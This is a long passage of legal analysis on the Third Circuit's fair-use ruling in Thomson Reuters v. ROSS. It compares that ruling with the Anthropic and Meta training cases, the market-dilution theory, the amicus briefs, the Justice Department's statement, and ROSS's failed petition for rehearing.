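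Cendali told the panel that Bibas had thought ROSS did take the heart of Westlaw, but Bibas's opinion says only that several thousand headnotes could amount to that. Davies replied that ROSS could have trained on any other 0.08% of the headnotes. This is a good answer if the work is Westlaw as a whole. *The Nation* had picked the passages readers most wanted, while ROSS needed a supply of legal questions and no particular headnote mattered much. Thomson Reuters may be right that Westlaw's value comes from its editorial content, but a small and replaceable sample of that content is not its heart. But if the work is a single headnote, this argument doesn't help ROSS, because ROSS took nearly all of it.

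Whether the headnotes count as one work or many may matter again when the Delaware court considers damages. For statutory damages, the Copyright Act treats all parts of a compilation as one work and caps the award at $150,000 per work, even for wilful infringement. If the 2,243 headnotes counted separately, the usual minimum of $750 each would total about $1.7 million. The panel's view of a headnote under the third factor does not settle this question, because the damages provision has its own rule.

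### Copies that customers never saw

Bibas found that the third factor favored ROSS only because its users never received a headnote. He took this approach from *Authors Guild v. Google*, where Judge Leval had considered how much of the books Google made available to the public as a possible substitute for them.

Leval first found, however, that Google needed to copy whole books for its search tool to work, and then considered how much text the public could see. ROSS showed the public less of what it copied than Google did, but it had no comparable need to copy.

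Cendali criticized Bibas's reasoning on a different ground, arguing that visibility mattered in *Google Books* because the court was asking whether people would read snippets instead of books, whereas ROSS had built a competing platform with Westlaw's material. The distinction is reasonable, but it mostly repeats her argument about market harm and has little to do with how much ROSS took.

The wording of section 107 supports Thomson Reuters more than ROSS, because it refers to the portion "used", not the portion shown to customers. If visibility alone decided the third factor, a company could copy all 28 million headnotes and still win on that factor by keeping them on its own servers. Secrecy should still carry some weight, because readers can't use a hidden copy in place of the original, but this bears more directly on the fourth factor.

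Brinsa reports that the panel found ROSS had taken more than it needed, because the opinions were freely available and ROSS had no transformative purpose. This fills the gap in Bibas's reasoning, but it makes the panel's result on the third factor depend largely on its view of the first. If ROSS needed no headnotes, then even one was too many, and the calculations about Westlaw's size make no difference.

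### How the courts combined the factors

Bibas found that two factors favored each side. He gave the second factor less weight than the others and the fourth more. The panel found that three factors favored Thomson Reuters and one slightly favored ROSS, so it did not have to answer Montgomery-Reeves's question at argument about an even split.

Google won all four fair use factors in *Google v. Oracle*, so the case doesn't show that the second and third factors can outweigh the other two. Davies had suggested that it showed how ROSS could win with only the second and third in its favor, since the Supreme Court began with the second.

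The first and fourth factors decided the outcome in both courts. Montgomery-Reeves's short statement of the holding mentions ROSS's "highly similar purpose" and its aim to compete, but not the amount it copied. Bibas had found that the third factor favored ROSS and still reached the same result, so the panel's disagreement with him on that factor probably did not affect the outcome.

The three-to-one count of factors also makes the ruling look more lopsided than it was, because the panel used some facts more than once. The free opinions counted against ROSS under the first and third factors, and its plan to replace Westlaw counted against it under the first and fourth. A court that accepted training as a different purpose might therefore see several factors differently.

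### Cheaper access to the law

In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court told courts to consider the public benefits that copying is likely to produce. ROSS claimed three such benefits in its brief: its search engine would improve access to the law, a ruling in its favour would help AI development, and American national security depended on progress in AI. As evidence of the first, it cited a partnership with Northwestern University's law school on access to justice.

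ROSS also argued that the public needed competition with Westlaw. It said Thomson Reuters had bought Casetext, closed it as an independent service, added its features to Westlaw and raised prices. A new rival might well help lawyers and clients who struggle to pay for research. But the panel noted evidence that ROSS charged prices "in line with" Westlaw's, which weakens the claim that ROSS itself made research cheaper. Bibas had separately rejected ROSS's antitrust counterclaims and its defence that Thomson Reuters was misusing copyright to stifle competition.

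Bibas accepted that the public has an interest in access to the law, but said that judicial opinions are already freely available. He added that copyright also serves the public by rewarding people who build good research tools.

As with lost customers, the test is what difference the copying made. ROSS would have needed to show that the cost or delay of writing its own questions would have kept the product from lawyers who needed it. The panel's finding that ROSS could have used free opinions makes that hard to show.

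Brinsa reports that ROSS also warned the panel that a ruling against it would stall AI development. The panel showed little sympathy for treating AI as a special case in the opening paragraphs of its opinion. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that "new technology is often at the forefront of our copyright cases" and that the court regularly applies established principles to it.

### Why a jury did not decide

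Fair use is a mixed question of law and fact because a court must establish what happened and then decide what those facts mean under the law. In *Google v. Oracle*, a jury had found for Google, but the Supreme Court held that judges make the final decision on fair use. Judges should still defer to a jury's findings about disputed facts.

The judge's view of the law determines which facts a jury has to find. If building a competing substitute is enough to show harm, the jury doesn't need to decide why a particular firm left Westlaw. In 2025, Bibas could likewise leave open whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on headnotes.

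He wrote that no important question of "historical fact, intent, or factual prediction" remained. That claim is less convincing for the fourth factor, since the effect on a potential market is partly a prediction. He avoided a trial on that factor partly because ROSS bore the burden of proof and, he thought, had offered too little evidence for a jury to weigh.

Davies told the panel that this burden was unfair in practice because Thomson Reuters held the subscriber figures. He also said the record showed some customers leaving ROSS to return to Westlaw. Bove still asked whether ROSS had established that there was no market harm. Parties can demand documents from each other before trial, so Thomson Reuters's possession of the figures does not by itself excuse the gap in ROSS's evidence. The customers' return doesn't fill that gap either, because it shows only that some of Westlaw's losses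 were temporary.

Both companies had asked Bibas to decide fair use without a trial. A judge may deny both such requests, as he did in 2023. In 2025 he granted Thomson Reuters's motion on fair use in full and its motion on infringement in part. Unless a higher court reverses the fair use ruling, the Delaware jury is unlikely to consider that defense.

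## What the ruling means for generative AI

The panel did not decide whether a company may train generative AI on copyrighted work without permission. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the panel "went out of its way" to say so. But it also reported that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the panel's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

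Bibas had given a similar warning in 2025, when he noted that only non-generative AI was before him. The law firm FKKS thought this would help generative developers distinguish their cases. Thomson Reuters also wanted a limited ruling and told the Third Circuit in its brief, "This is not a generative AI case," as Practice Source reports. A narrow ruling was easier to win, and Thomson Reuters, which sells generative AI tools, may someday want a fair-use defence.

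ROSS's search engine could not raise several questions that matter a great deal in generative cases:

- whether a model that can recite parts of a book contains a copy of it;
- whether a summary or imitation written by a model infringes;
- whether large numbers of machine-written works can harm the market for human ones;
- how much it matters that a developer trained on pirated copies.

Brinsa reports that the panel also expressly declined to decide whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly is original enough for copyright. The answer matters to developers who train on lightly edited public documents.

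### Where the ruling binds other courts

A precedential decision of the Third Circuit binds the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Its later three-judge panels must follow the decision too, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the law. Copyright suits are heard in federal court, so state judges will rarely have to consider it.

Federal trial courts in the Third Circuit must follow the holding and the reasoning the panel needed to reach it. A trial judge in Philadelphia could no longer hold that training always has a different purpose from the works used for it, because ROSS would have won under that rule. The judge could still find that a particular generative model has a different purpose.

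Authors, news outlets and music labels have filed dozens of suits over AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The best-known suits are in California and New York, where courts don't have to follow the Third Circuit's ruling. Copyright owners could try to file more suits in Delaware, where many AI companies are incorporated and can therefore generally be sued. But a defendant can ask to move the case to another court, which will normally follow its own appeals court's reading of federal law. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, in Delaware in 2023. After more than two years of argument over jurisdiction, Getty dropped that suit and filed another in San Francisco.

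Courts outside the Third Circuit don't have to follow the ruling, though they may find it persuasive. Stevens & Lee predicted before the decision that an affirmance would "lend significant weight" to copyright owners suing OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Other courts will read the ruling because it is the first appellate decision on AI training, but how much weight it deserves depends on how closely the facts of their cases match those in ROSS.

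Lawyers began citing the ruling within weeks in *In re OpenAI*, a group of cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial, and that on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. Stein must follow the Second Circuit, whose decisions in *Texaco*, *Authors Guild v. Google* and *TVEyes* already address many of the same questions. He can adopt the Third Circuit's reasoning only where it is consistent with those decisions.

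### What the California judges decided

The two most important rulings on training generative AI, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, came from the federal trial court in San Francisco in June 2025. The judges in both cases refused to count lost training fees. Both developers won on training, but for different reasons.

| | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
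|---|---|---|---|
| Works in dispute | 2,243 headnotes | Books, in a suit by three authors | Books by thirteen authors |
| What users received | Passages from public judicial opinions | New text from Claude, with no claim that it reproduced the authors' books | New text from Llama, with no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books |
| Character of the training | Minimally transformative, at best | Exceedingly transformative | Highly transformative |
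| Market harm from training | Competition with Westlaw | None that copyright law counts | Possible, but the authors had no evidence |
| Training was fair use? | No | Yes | Yes, on the evidence in that case |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's copying as several separate uses. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup held that this was fair use because each scan replaced a paper copy the company had paid for. He also held that training Claude on books was fair use. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. The headline of Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) also distinguishes training, which it calls fair use, from building pirate libraries.

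Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended the case, so the Ninth Circuit will not review Alsup's ruling on training. The settlement covers past copying of the listed books, but it doesn't license future training or resolve claims about what Claude writes. Developers can still cite Alsup's reasoning, but it is a trial judge's opinion, so no other judge has to follow it.

Judge Vince Chhabria was much less confident in *Kadrey*. He found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains, but they had presented no useful evidence of it. Chhabria said his ruling established only that these authors had made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. The ruling covered only the thirteen authors.

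EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* treats both decisions as dependent on the evidence before each judge. That is especially true of *Kadrey*, because Chhabria thought authors with better evidence of market harm would often win.

These findings about purpose would conflict with the Third Circuit's only if a court treated training as transformative regardless of what the finished system did. Judge Alsup came close to that in parts of *Bartz*, where he compared training to a person reading books to learn to write.

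### The market-dilution theory

The argument that Chhabria wanted to hear in *Kadrey* is called market dilution. It concerns works that a model helps people write, even if they copy no particular book:

1. A developer copies many novels to train a model.
2. People use the model to produce new novels much faster and more cheaply than human authors can.
3. Readers buy some of these instead of human-written novels, or can no longer find the human-written ones.
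4. The authors' lost sales count against the developer, because it used their books to build the model.

Chhabria expected the effect to vary by author. A flood of machine-written romance or spy novels might badly hurt the typical author in those genres, while a famous novelist's readers would probably keep buying that novelist's books. He thought new authors might suffer most, because nobody is looking for their work yet.

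Alsup rejected the theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria replied that one person with a language model can produce far more competing text than a classroom of children, with far less effort. This is a good answer about scale, but it doesn't settle which kinds of competition count as harm under copyright law. A school that photocopied novels for its pupils without paying might infringe, but the harm would be the lost sales of those novels, not sales lost to books the pupils later wrote.

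The Third Circuit's decision helps authors with the fourth step. ROSS's customers never received a headnote, yet the panel counted competition from ROSS's product as harm to Westlaw. In a court that follows the panel, a developer can't rebut a dilution argument just by showing that its model's novels contain no copied sentences.

However, the decision alone isn't enough for authors to win against companies that sell general AI models. ROSS built one product and sold it in Westlaw's market. A company that sells a general model doesn't publish romance novels. Its customers decide whether to write them, and most use the model for something else. An author would have to persuade a court that the developer is responsible for competition from its customers' many books, which the panel had no reason to consider.

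An author would also need to separate the sales lost to unlicensed copying from those lost to AI itself. Suppose a novelist used to sell 10,000 books a year and sells 8,000 after language models become common. If a model trained only on licensed and public-domain books would have reduced her sales to 8,500, the copying accounts for 500 of the lost sales and the technology for the other 1,500. Measuring the real figures would be hard, and the plaintiffs in Judge Chhabria's case had not tried to do so.

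Sag (2026) told Stein in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights "are a poor fit" for the collective harms that people call dilution. The argument has some merit. Removing one novelist's books from the training material would hardly change a large model, so almost no author could show that copying her book caused her loss. Authors can respond that, under *Campbell*, courts must ask what would happen if the copying became widespread. That lets a court consider all the books together, though the instruction was written for many people copying in the same way, not for one company copying many works.

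Sag conceded that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" might count as harm in appropriate circumstances. By contrast, *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) about its own brief in the OpenAI cases, calls the dilution theory "antithetical to the purposes of copyright". It says those purposes are to promote progress, not to shield established owners from competition.

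### The Copyright Office's position

The US Copyright Office found that some generative AI training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It issued its report in pre-publication form in May 2025, a month before the California rulings. In the Office's view, training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but how transformative depends on what the model does and how the developer releases it. The Office considered fair use most likely for non-commercial research that doesn't reproduce the works, and least likely for commercial copying, especially from pirate sites, to produce material that competes with the originals in existing markets.

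The Office rejected the developers' argument that training is inherently non-expressive, because a language model learns how writers choose and arrange words and can use what it has learned to write. It also doubted their comparison with human learning, since people remember books imperfectly and can't make perfect copies of millions of them within days. Both points are stronger against a generative model than against ROSS's ranking program, which learned nothing about how to write.

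The Office also endorsed market dilution, while admitting that no court had yet applied it to AI. Chhabria discussed dilution within weeks. Courts don't have to accept the Office's views on fair use, and Alsup reached a different conclusion about dilution. But the Office's approach to purpose is similar to the Third Circuit's later one, because both look beyond the technical act of training to how the system is used.

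### Which of the panel's reasons carry over

ROSS's system produced no text of its own, so developers of generative AI will argue that their models are different. A model that drafts letters and explains physics adds a great deal that is new, which favours fair use under *Campbell*. CCIA compares such models to cameras and word processors, which also help people create things.

But a language model may also repeat passages from its training material or write a close substitute for them, a risk ROSS never faced. In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claims about ChatGPT's output, reasoning that a jury could find its summaries of works such as George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the books. Sag argues that a court should judge transformation by what a model writes "under realistic conditions", which would exclude passages extracted with elaborate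 prompts no ordinary customer would use. This is a sensible test, though a developer could still fail it if ordinary prompts produced copies or close substitutes.

The distinction between generative and non-generative AI is also blurry, because many products now search for documents and then write an answer based on them. If ROSS had added a paragraph summarizing the passages it found, its system would have become generative, but its reasons for copying headnotes would have been the same. A court that cares about the purpose of copying shouldn't give that change much weight.

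Direct competition is harder to show for generative AI. ROSS advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, but chatbots aren't advertised as alternatives to particular novels. General models do compete with some of the works they were trained on, such as encyclopaedias, programming guides and stock photographs. Their developers might therefore have a good defence against a novelist but a poor one against the publisher of a reference book, even though the same training run copied both works.

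The panel's comparison of purposes is difficult to apply to a general model. ROSS trained its program for one job, which the panel could compare with Westlaw's, but a general model has thousands of uses. Its developer will describe the purpose as building a tool for general use, while a publisher will point to the one use that resembles its own business. *Warhol*'s focus on the use the owner complains about doesn't settle this, because the developer makes the training copies before anyone has chosen a use. A court can't neatly match each copy to a customer's later request for a recipe or a poem. The panel didn't face this problem, and its opinion offers little help with it.

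The argument about whether copying was necessary applies only partly to generative AI. ROSS could have written its own questions, but a language-model developer can't easily write a replacement for millions of books. The developer has a stronger basis than ROSS did for arguing that nobody owns patterns of language and that a computer can learn them only by copying text. A similar argument won in *Sega*, although the developer isn't trying to make its product compatible with another company's.

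A copyright owner can reply that the developer didn't need its particular text, because public-domain and openly licensed writing is plentiful. In 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit EleutherAI trained two small language models on such material alone, and these performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size. This shows that useful models don't require unlicensed books, but not that a developer could build a leading model of 2026 the same way. A collection of mostly old books and government documents would also teach a model little about recent fiction or journalism. A court would need evidence of how much worse the model would be without the copyright owner's text, and ROSS never supplied that kind of evidence about its own questions.

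On licensing, many copyright owners now have stronger evidence than Thomson Reuters, which had no headnote licences to cite. The Copyright Alliance (2026) listed several agreements in its brief in the OpenAI cases, including OpenAI's with the Associated Press, Perplexity's with Getty Images, and Stability AI's with both Universal and Warner Music. If the panel could find a developing market for headnotes, a court that followed it would have little trouble finding one for news or recorded music.

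Sag answers with the familiar objections that owners can't control markets for transformative uses and that developers buy some licences only to get access or avoid a lawsuit. He adds that licensing "at internet scale is impossible". That argument is strong for anonymous web pages but weak for newspapers and record labels, because developers can contact them directly.

### Should generative AI developers be worried?

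Nine days after the ruling, the Copyright Alliance published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), whose title states the broad reading of the decision. The organization's brief to Stein later that month cites the ruling in a section arguing that AI training has no transformative purpose, and that such a purpose wouldn't settle the fair use question anyway. Other sections distinguish the search engine and software precedents that developers rely on, and argue that courts shouldn't rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

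Under the broad reading, if fair use didn't protect ROSS, it should hardly protect a generative AI developer that copies more creative material and produces competing expression. ROSS copied short, factual texts, showed none of them to customers and used them to help people find public documents. A generative AI developer may copy whole novels, which get more protection under the second fair use factor, and its model can produce text that readers use in place of human writing.

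The ruling is a good argument against the claim that copying inside a training system is automatically fair. CCIA says something close to that when it describes training as "intermediate, non-expressive copying for a purely computational purpose". ROSS's copying also fit that description, which did little to help ROSS. A judge who agrees with the panel will ask what the computation was for.

The comparison leaves out the facts that hurt ROSS most, though. ROSS wanted its product to serve the same purpose as Westlaw, competed for Westlaw's customers and had a free alternative to copying. A general model trained on novels serves a different purpose from the novels and competes only partly for their readers, and its developer may have no free alternative to copying. The comparison should include these differences, which favour the developer, as well as those that favour authors.

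People who want to confine the ruling to its facts can quote the panel's description of "an ordinary copyright case". They can also cite the Copyright Alliance, which told Stein at the start of its own brief that earlier fair-use decisions "do not dictate the outcome" of later ones, even when the technology is similar. The Alliance was writing about the developers' precedents, but its point applies equally well to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Brinsa thinks the decision matters a good deal to AI companies, but warns that anyone reading it as a ruling on ChatGPT "is reading something that isn't there".

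The narrow reading is wrong if it rests only on the fact that ROSS's system was not generative, because the panel's reasoning on purpose, need and substitution did not depend on that fact. Developers of generative AI can still often distinguish the decision on other facts. It should worry them most where a model serves the same function as the material it was trained on. Three examples show how much that varies.

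### A legal assistant trained on headnotes

Suppose a Westlaw rival trains a language model on headnotes and sells lawyers an assistant that answers legal questions in complete paragraphs. Unlike ROSS's engine, the assistant writes new text. It might explain how a rule applies to a client's lease, which no headnote does.

Thomson Reuters should still win, and a judge in Delaware would find it hard to rule otherwise. Like Westlaw, the rival wants to help lawyers find and understand the law, and it competes for the same subscriptions. It could train on free opinions or pay its own lawyers to summarize them. The new paragraphs give it a somewhat stronger claim to transformative use than ROSS had, but if the model has learned to state points of law as Westlaw's editors do, its answers are a closer substitute for headnotes than anything ROSS offered. An answer that repeats a headnote's original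 wording might also infringe, regardless of whether the training did.

A Westlaw rival would have a better case if it had trained a general model on a huge collection of text that happened to include some headnotes quoted on public websites. The rival would not have chosen the headnotes to train the model to do what Westlaw does, and removing them would barely change the product. This would weaken the link between the headnotes and any customer Westlaw lost, though it wouldn't by itself make the copying lawful.

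### A general model trained on novels

A developer that trains a general model on novels is in the same position as Anthropic and Meta. People read a novel for its story, but they may use the model to fix a spreadsheet. The developer can therefore accept the panel's approach to the first fair use factor, which considers the purpose of the product rather than of the training, and still find a large difference in purpose.

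The free alternative is more of a problem for the developer. The developer didn't need any particular novel, and publishers such as HarperCollins have sold training rights to some of their books. A judge who took the panel's remark about ease literally might ask why the developer didn't buy what was for sale and do without the rest. But need matters less when the new purpose is very different, because *Warhol* requires a stronger justification mainly when two uses share a purpose. With evidence like that in *Kadrey*, the developer should probably still win, even in a court bound by the Third Circuit.

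Good evidence of dilution could change that. Authors might show that sales in a genre fell as AI-written books appeared, that readers treated those books as substitutes for human-written ones, and that models trained without copyrighted novels wrote noticeably worse fiction. Without evidence of the last point, the lost sales may be due to AI in general rather than to the copying.

The case would look quite different if the developer trained a model on romance novels and sold it as a tool for writing romance novels. The developer's purpose would be close to the novelists', and it would have chosen their books because they were good examples of what it wanted to produce. It would resemble ROSS in almost every respect except that its output would be more creative, and that difference would be hard to count in its favour.

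### A model that answers questions about the news

The news cases before Stein fall between the other two. *The New York Times* and other publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to make products that compete with them. OpenAI and Microsoft answer, in Hendrix's summary, that the models "learn" from the articles and don't reproduce them. Some people do ask chatbots for the day's news instead of visiting a newspaper's website.

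Developers copy old articles to train a model, which learns language and a good deal of history from them. But training ends on some date, so when a user asks about this morning's news, the system usually has to find and copy recent articles. Most of the competition with today's newspaper comes from this later copying. A court could therefore find the training fair and the later copying unfair, much as Judge Alsup considered Anthropic's uses separately.

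The panel's reasoning fits the second step fairly well. A newspaper and a news chatbot both tell people what has happened, and a reader who gets a full answer from the chatbot may not need the article. Publishers can also point to licensing deals. The Copyright Office thought that looking up articles to summarize them was less likely to be transformative than training. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same Manhattan court, refused to dismiss publishers' claims that summaries by the AI company Cohere could replace their articles.

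The developer has two replies that ROSS lacked. First, if only one newspaper has reported a story, the system needs that newspaper's article to answer a question about it, whereas ROSS needed no particular headnote. Second, nobody owns the facts in the article. When a reader wants only the score of a match or the name of a new minister, the publisher loses a visit, but copyright generally doesn't protect against that loss, for the reason Judge Leval gave in *Authors Guild v. Google*. A chatbot that gives the fact in a sentence and links to the article is in a much better position than one that retells the whole article.

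*TVEyes* is a closer precedent for Stein on much of this. The service in that case needed Fox's particular programmes but still lost, because it gave customers so much of what Fox sold. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* would help the publishers most on training itself, if they could show that OpenAI used their articles to build a product for delivering news. That is harder to show for a general model than it was for ROSS's search engine.

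A win on fair use might not end a dispute over AI training. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2026 also accused it of circumventing technological protections, and a court could find the training fair without resolving that claim. Williams (2026) wrote in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* on November 5 that American courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

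## Reactions and the request for review by the full court

Because the law on AI training was unsettled, many outsiders had a stake in ROSS's appeal. They could file friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs to explain how a ruling would affect people other than the parties. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, whose author joined one of the briefs for ROSS, lists ten briefs supporting ROSS from September 2025 and twelve supporting Thomson Reuters from November 2025.

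### Who took which side

The main groups and their interests were:

| Side | Supporters | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| ROSS | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Internet Archive, Public Knowledge and Public.Resource.Org | Freedom to copy and share legal texts and other material of public interest |
| ROSS | American Library Association and Association of Research Libraries | The fair-use rules that let libraries digitize and search their collections |
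| ROSS | CCIA, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, which represent technology companies | Licence fees and damages that their members might owe for training AI |
| ROSS | Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms | Room for new legal search services to compete with Westlaw |
| ROSS | Authors Alliance | Authors' freedom to build on earlier works and reach more readers |
| Thomson Reuters | Relx, which owns LexisNexis | Control over its own headnotes |
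| Thomson Reuters | Association of American Publishers and News/Media Alliance | Income from licensing books, journals and news |
| Thomson Reuters | Recording Industry Association of America and National Music Publishers Association | Income from licensing recordings and songs |
| Thomson Reuters | Disney, Paramount, Sony Pictures, Universal and Warner Bros. | Control over films and characters that AI can imitate |
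| Thomson Reuters | American National Standards Institute and six other standards organizations | Sales of standards that governments adopt into law |

Relx sided with Thomson Reuters even though its LexisNexis service is Westlaw's main rival. A win for ROSS might have let LexisNexis train a search tool on Westlaw's headnotes for free, but Westlaw and every startup could then have done the same with LexisNexis's headnotes. The legal research industry therefore split between companies that own large collections of annotations and companies that don't.

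Some of these groups were continuing older disputes. Public.Resource.Org won the 2020 Supreme Court case about Georgia's annotated statutes, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit allowed it to post technical standards. The American National Standards Institute represents organizations that sell such standards. Both sides could expect a ruling on who owns a summary of the law to affect their dispute over standards.

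Copyright scholars also disagreed in their briefs to the panel. One group of law professors filed a brief supporting ROSS, as did Brian Frye, Jess Miers and Mateusz Blaszczyk, while 15 professors signed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters.

A Stanford clinic represented the new legal research services. Stanford Law School's article on the clinic's brief quotes a Westlaw headnote, "Originality, for copyright purposes, is constitutionally mandated for all works", and says fair use allows the clinic's students to quote it without permission. That is right, but their case is much easier than ROSS's because they quoted one sentence to comment on it, while ROSS wanted thousands as material for training its AI.

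### The Justice Department's statement

In March 2026, after the parties had filed their briefs, ROSS wrote to the panel about two court filings by Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), ROSS argued that the filings showed how heavily the government relies on AI models, and that a finding of fair use was therefore "paramount" to national security. The argument was weak because the government's need for AI doesn't show that building it required copying Westlaw's headnotes.

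ROSS gained more useful support on September 1, when the Justice Department filed a 19-page statement of interest in *In re OpenAI*, the copyright litigation before Judge Stein in Manhattan. A federal statute lets the department file such statements without the court's permission in cases where the government is not a party. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the filing as apparently the government's first direct intervention in the AI-training cases.

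The department argued that training large language models on copyrighted text is highly transformative and generally fair. Its main points were:

- **Training and output are separate.** A court should judge the copying done to train a model apart from anything the model later writes. An infringing answer would not make the training unlawful.
- **Restrictions would help other countries.** Rules that burden American AI companies would "threaten national security", in words quoted by The Next Web (2026), and give an advantage to foreign adversaries without such rules.
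- **Licence fees would favour the largest companies.** Smaller developers would find it harder to pay them.
- **Market dilution is a bad theory.** IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) quotes the department as calling Judge Chhabria's approach to market harm in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed".

The government's filing was much more favourable to developers than the Copyright Office's 2025 report, which had endorsed the market dilution theory and declined to treat all training alike. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that the filing surprised key agencies, so the government may be less united on the subject than the filing suggests.

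ROSS drew the Third Circuit's attention to the statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360. The text supports that reply. The U.S. Department of Justice's (2026) arguments concern large language models that people use to write, and ROSS's ranking program did not generate text, although the department's stated interest in "training AI models on written works" seems broad enough to include it. The department's argument against market dilution was also irrelevant, because Thomson Reuters complained of a direct competitor, not large numbers of machine-written works.

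The department's first point was more useful to ROSS. If a court must judge training separately from the finished product, it can't find that ROSS's training shared Westlaw's purpose merely because both companies sold legal research. The law professor Matthew Sag highlighted this separation in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) and wrote that the department "mostly gets it right".

However, the department was asking Stein to separate training from infringing output, and ROSS's product had no infringing output. The panel counted the product against ROSS for a different reason, which was that it competed with Westlaw. The department's statement also doesn't bind any court, so the panel was free to disagree with it, and the panel ruled against ROSS four weeks later.

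### Responses to the ruling

Within three days, ROSS said in a statement, "We intend to seek review by the Supreme Court," according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

The groups that had filed briefs mostly kept to their positions. Authors Alliance objected to the three-judge panel's treatment of merger and hoped that other judges would not repeat what it considered a mistake. The Copyright Alliance said that generative AI developers should worry. The OpenAI litigation matters more to most of these groups because it concerns the kind of AI that their members build or see as a threat.

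ROSS's lawyer, Yaira Dubin of Gibson Dunn, later said that the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability. The damages could indeed be large. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, a developer that infringed a million separately registered works could owe $750 million. But the Copyright Act already created that risk, and the panel increased it mainly for developers whose products serve the same purpose as the works they copied.

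### The petition for rehearing

A party that loses before a three-judge panel can ask the full court to rehear the case, called rehearing en banc. ROSS originally had until October 13 to do so. On October 7 it asked for three more weeks, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). ROSS said the issues were complex and called the ruling "the first appellate case to address" fair use in AI training. Thomson Reuters did not object, and the clerk extended the deadline to November 3, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

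The federal appellate rules say that rehearing en banc is "not favored". A petition has to claim at least one of the following:

- the panel's decision conflicts with an earlier decision of the same court;
- it conflicts with a decision of the Supreme Court;
- it conflicts with an authoritative decision of another federal appeals court;
- the case raises a question of exceptional importance.

The full court will rehear the case only if a majority of its active judges, excluding any who are disqualified, vote to do so. Bibas is an active Third Circuit judge, but federal law bars judges from hearing appeals in cases they tried. The winning side may answer the petition only if the court asks it to.

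The Third Circuit's own procedures are a further obstacle, because the court does not ordinarily rehear a case when the panel stated the law correctly and the dispute is only about how it applied the law to the evidence. This helps explain why ROSS argued in its petition, as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question." Asking the wrong question would be a legal error, not just a misjudgment of the facts.

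ROSS's earlier arguments in the appeal show which questions it thought were the right ones:

- **Originality.** The panel asked whether editors make choices when they write headnotes. ROSS wanted it to ask what the finished sentence adds to the judge's holding.
- **Purpose.** The panel asked what ROSS's platform was for. ROSS wanted it to ask what the training did with the headnotes.
- **Market harm.** The panel asked whether the two products competed. ROSS wanted it to ask whether customers had received any of Westlaw's expression.

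ROSS had a serious argument on the last two, but winning it might not have changed the outcome, because the panel's finding that ROSS had no need to copy would have remained. Judges have less reason to rehear a case if it would probably end the same way on another ground.

The claim of exceptional importance was also open to challenge. The ruling was important because it was the first by an appeals court on AI training and fair use, but that also meant no other appeals court had disagreed with it. The nearest thing to a conflict was the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Connectix*, which the panel had already distinguished because the copying in that case was necessary.

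The need to reconsider a precedent can persuade a full court to rehear a case, as a recent exception shows. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the full Ninth Circuit would rehear a dispute over a tattoo of Miles Davis by the artist Kat Von D. The court planned to reconsider its long-standing test for copyright infringement, which a three-judge panel cannot change. No comparable precedent had forced the Third Circuit panel to rule against ROSS.

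The Third Circuit denied ROSS's petition on December 2, 2026, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology news site Paktechstan. Appeals courts usually deny these petitions in a short order without reasons, so the denial doesn't show that the other judges agreed with the panel. The court would ordinarily have vacated the panel's opinion if it had granted rehearing, but because it didn't, the opinion remains binding in the Third Circuit.

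### The plan to go to the Supreme Court

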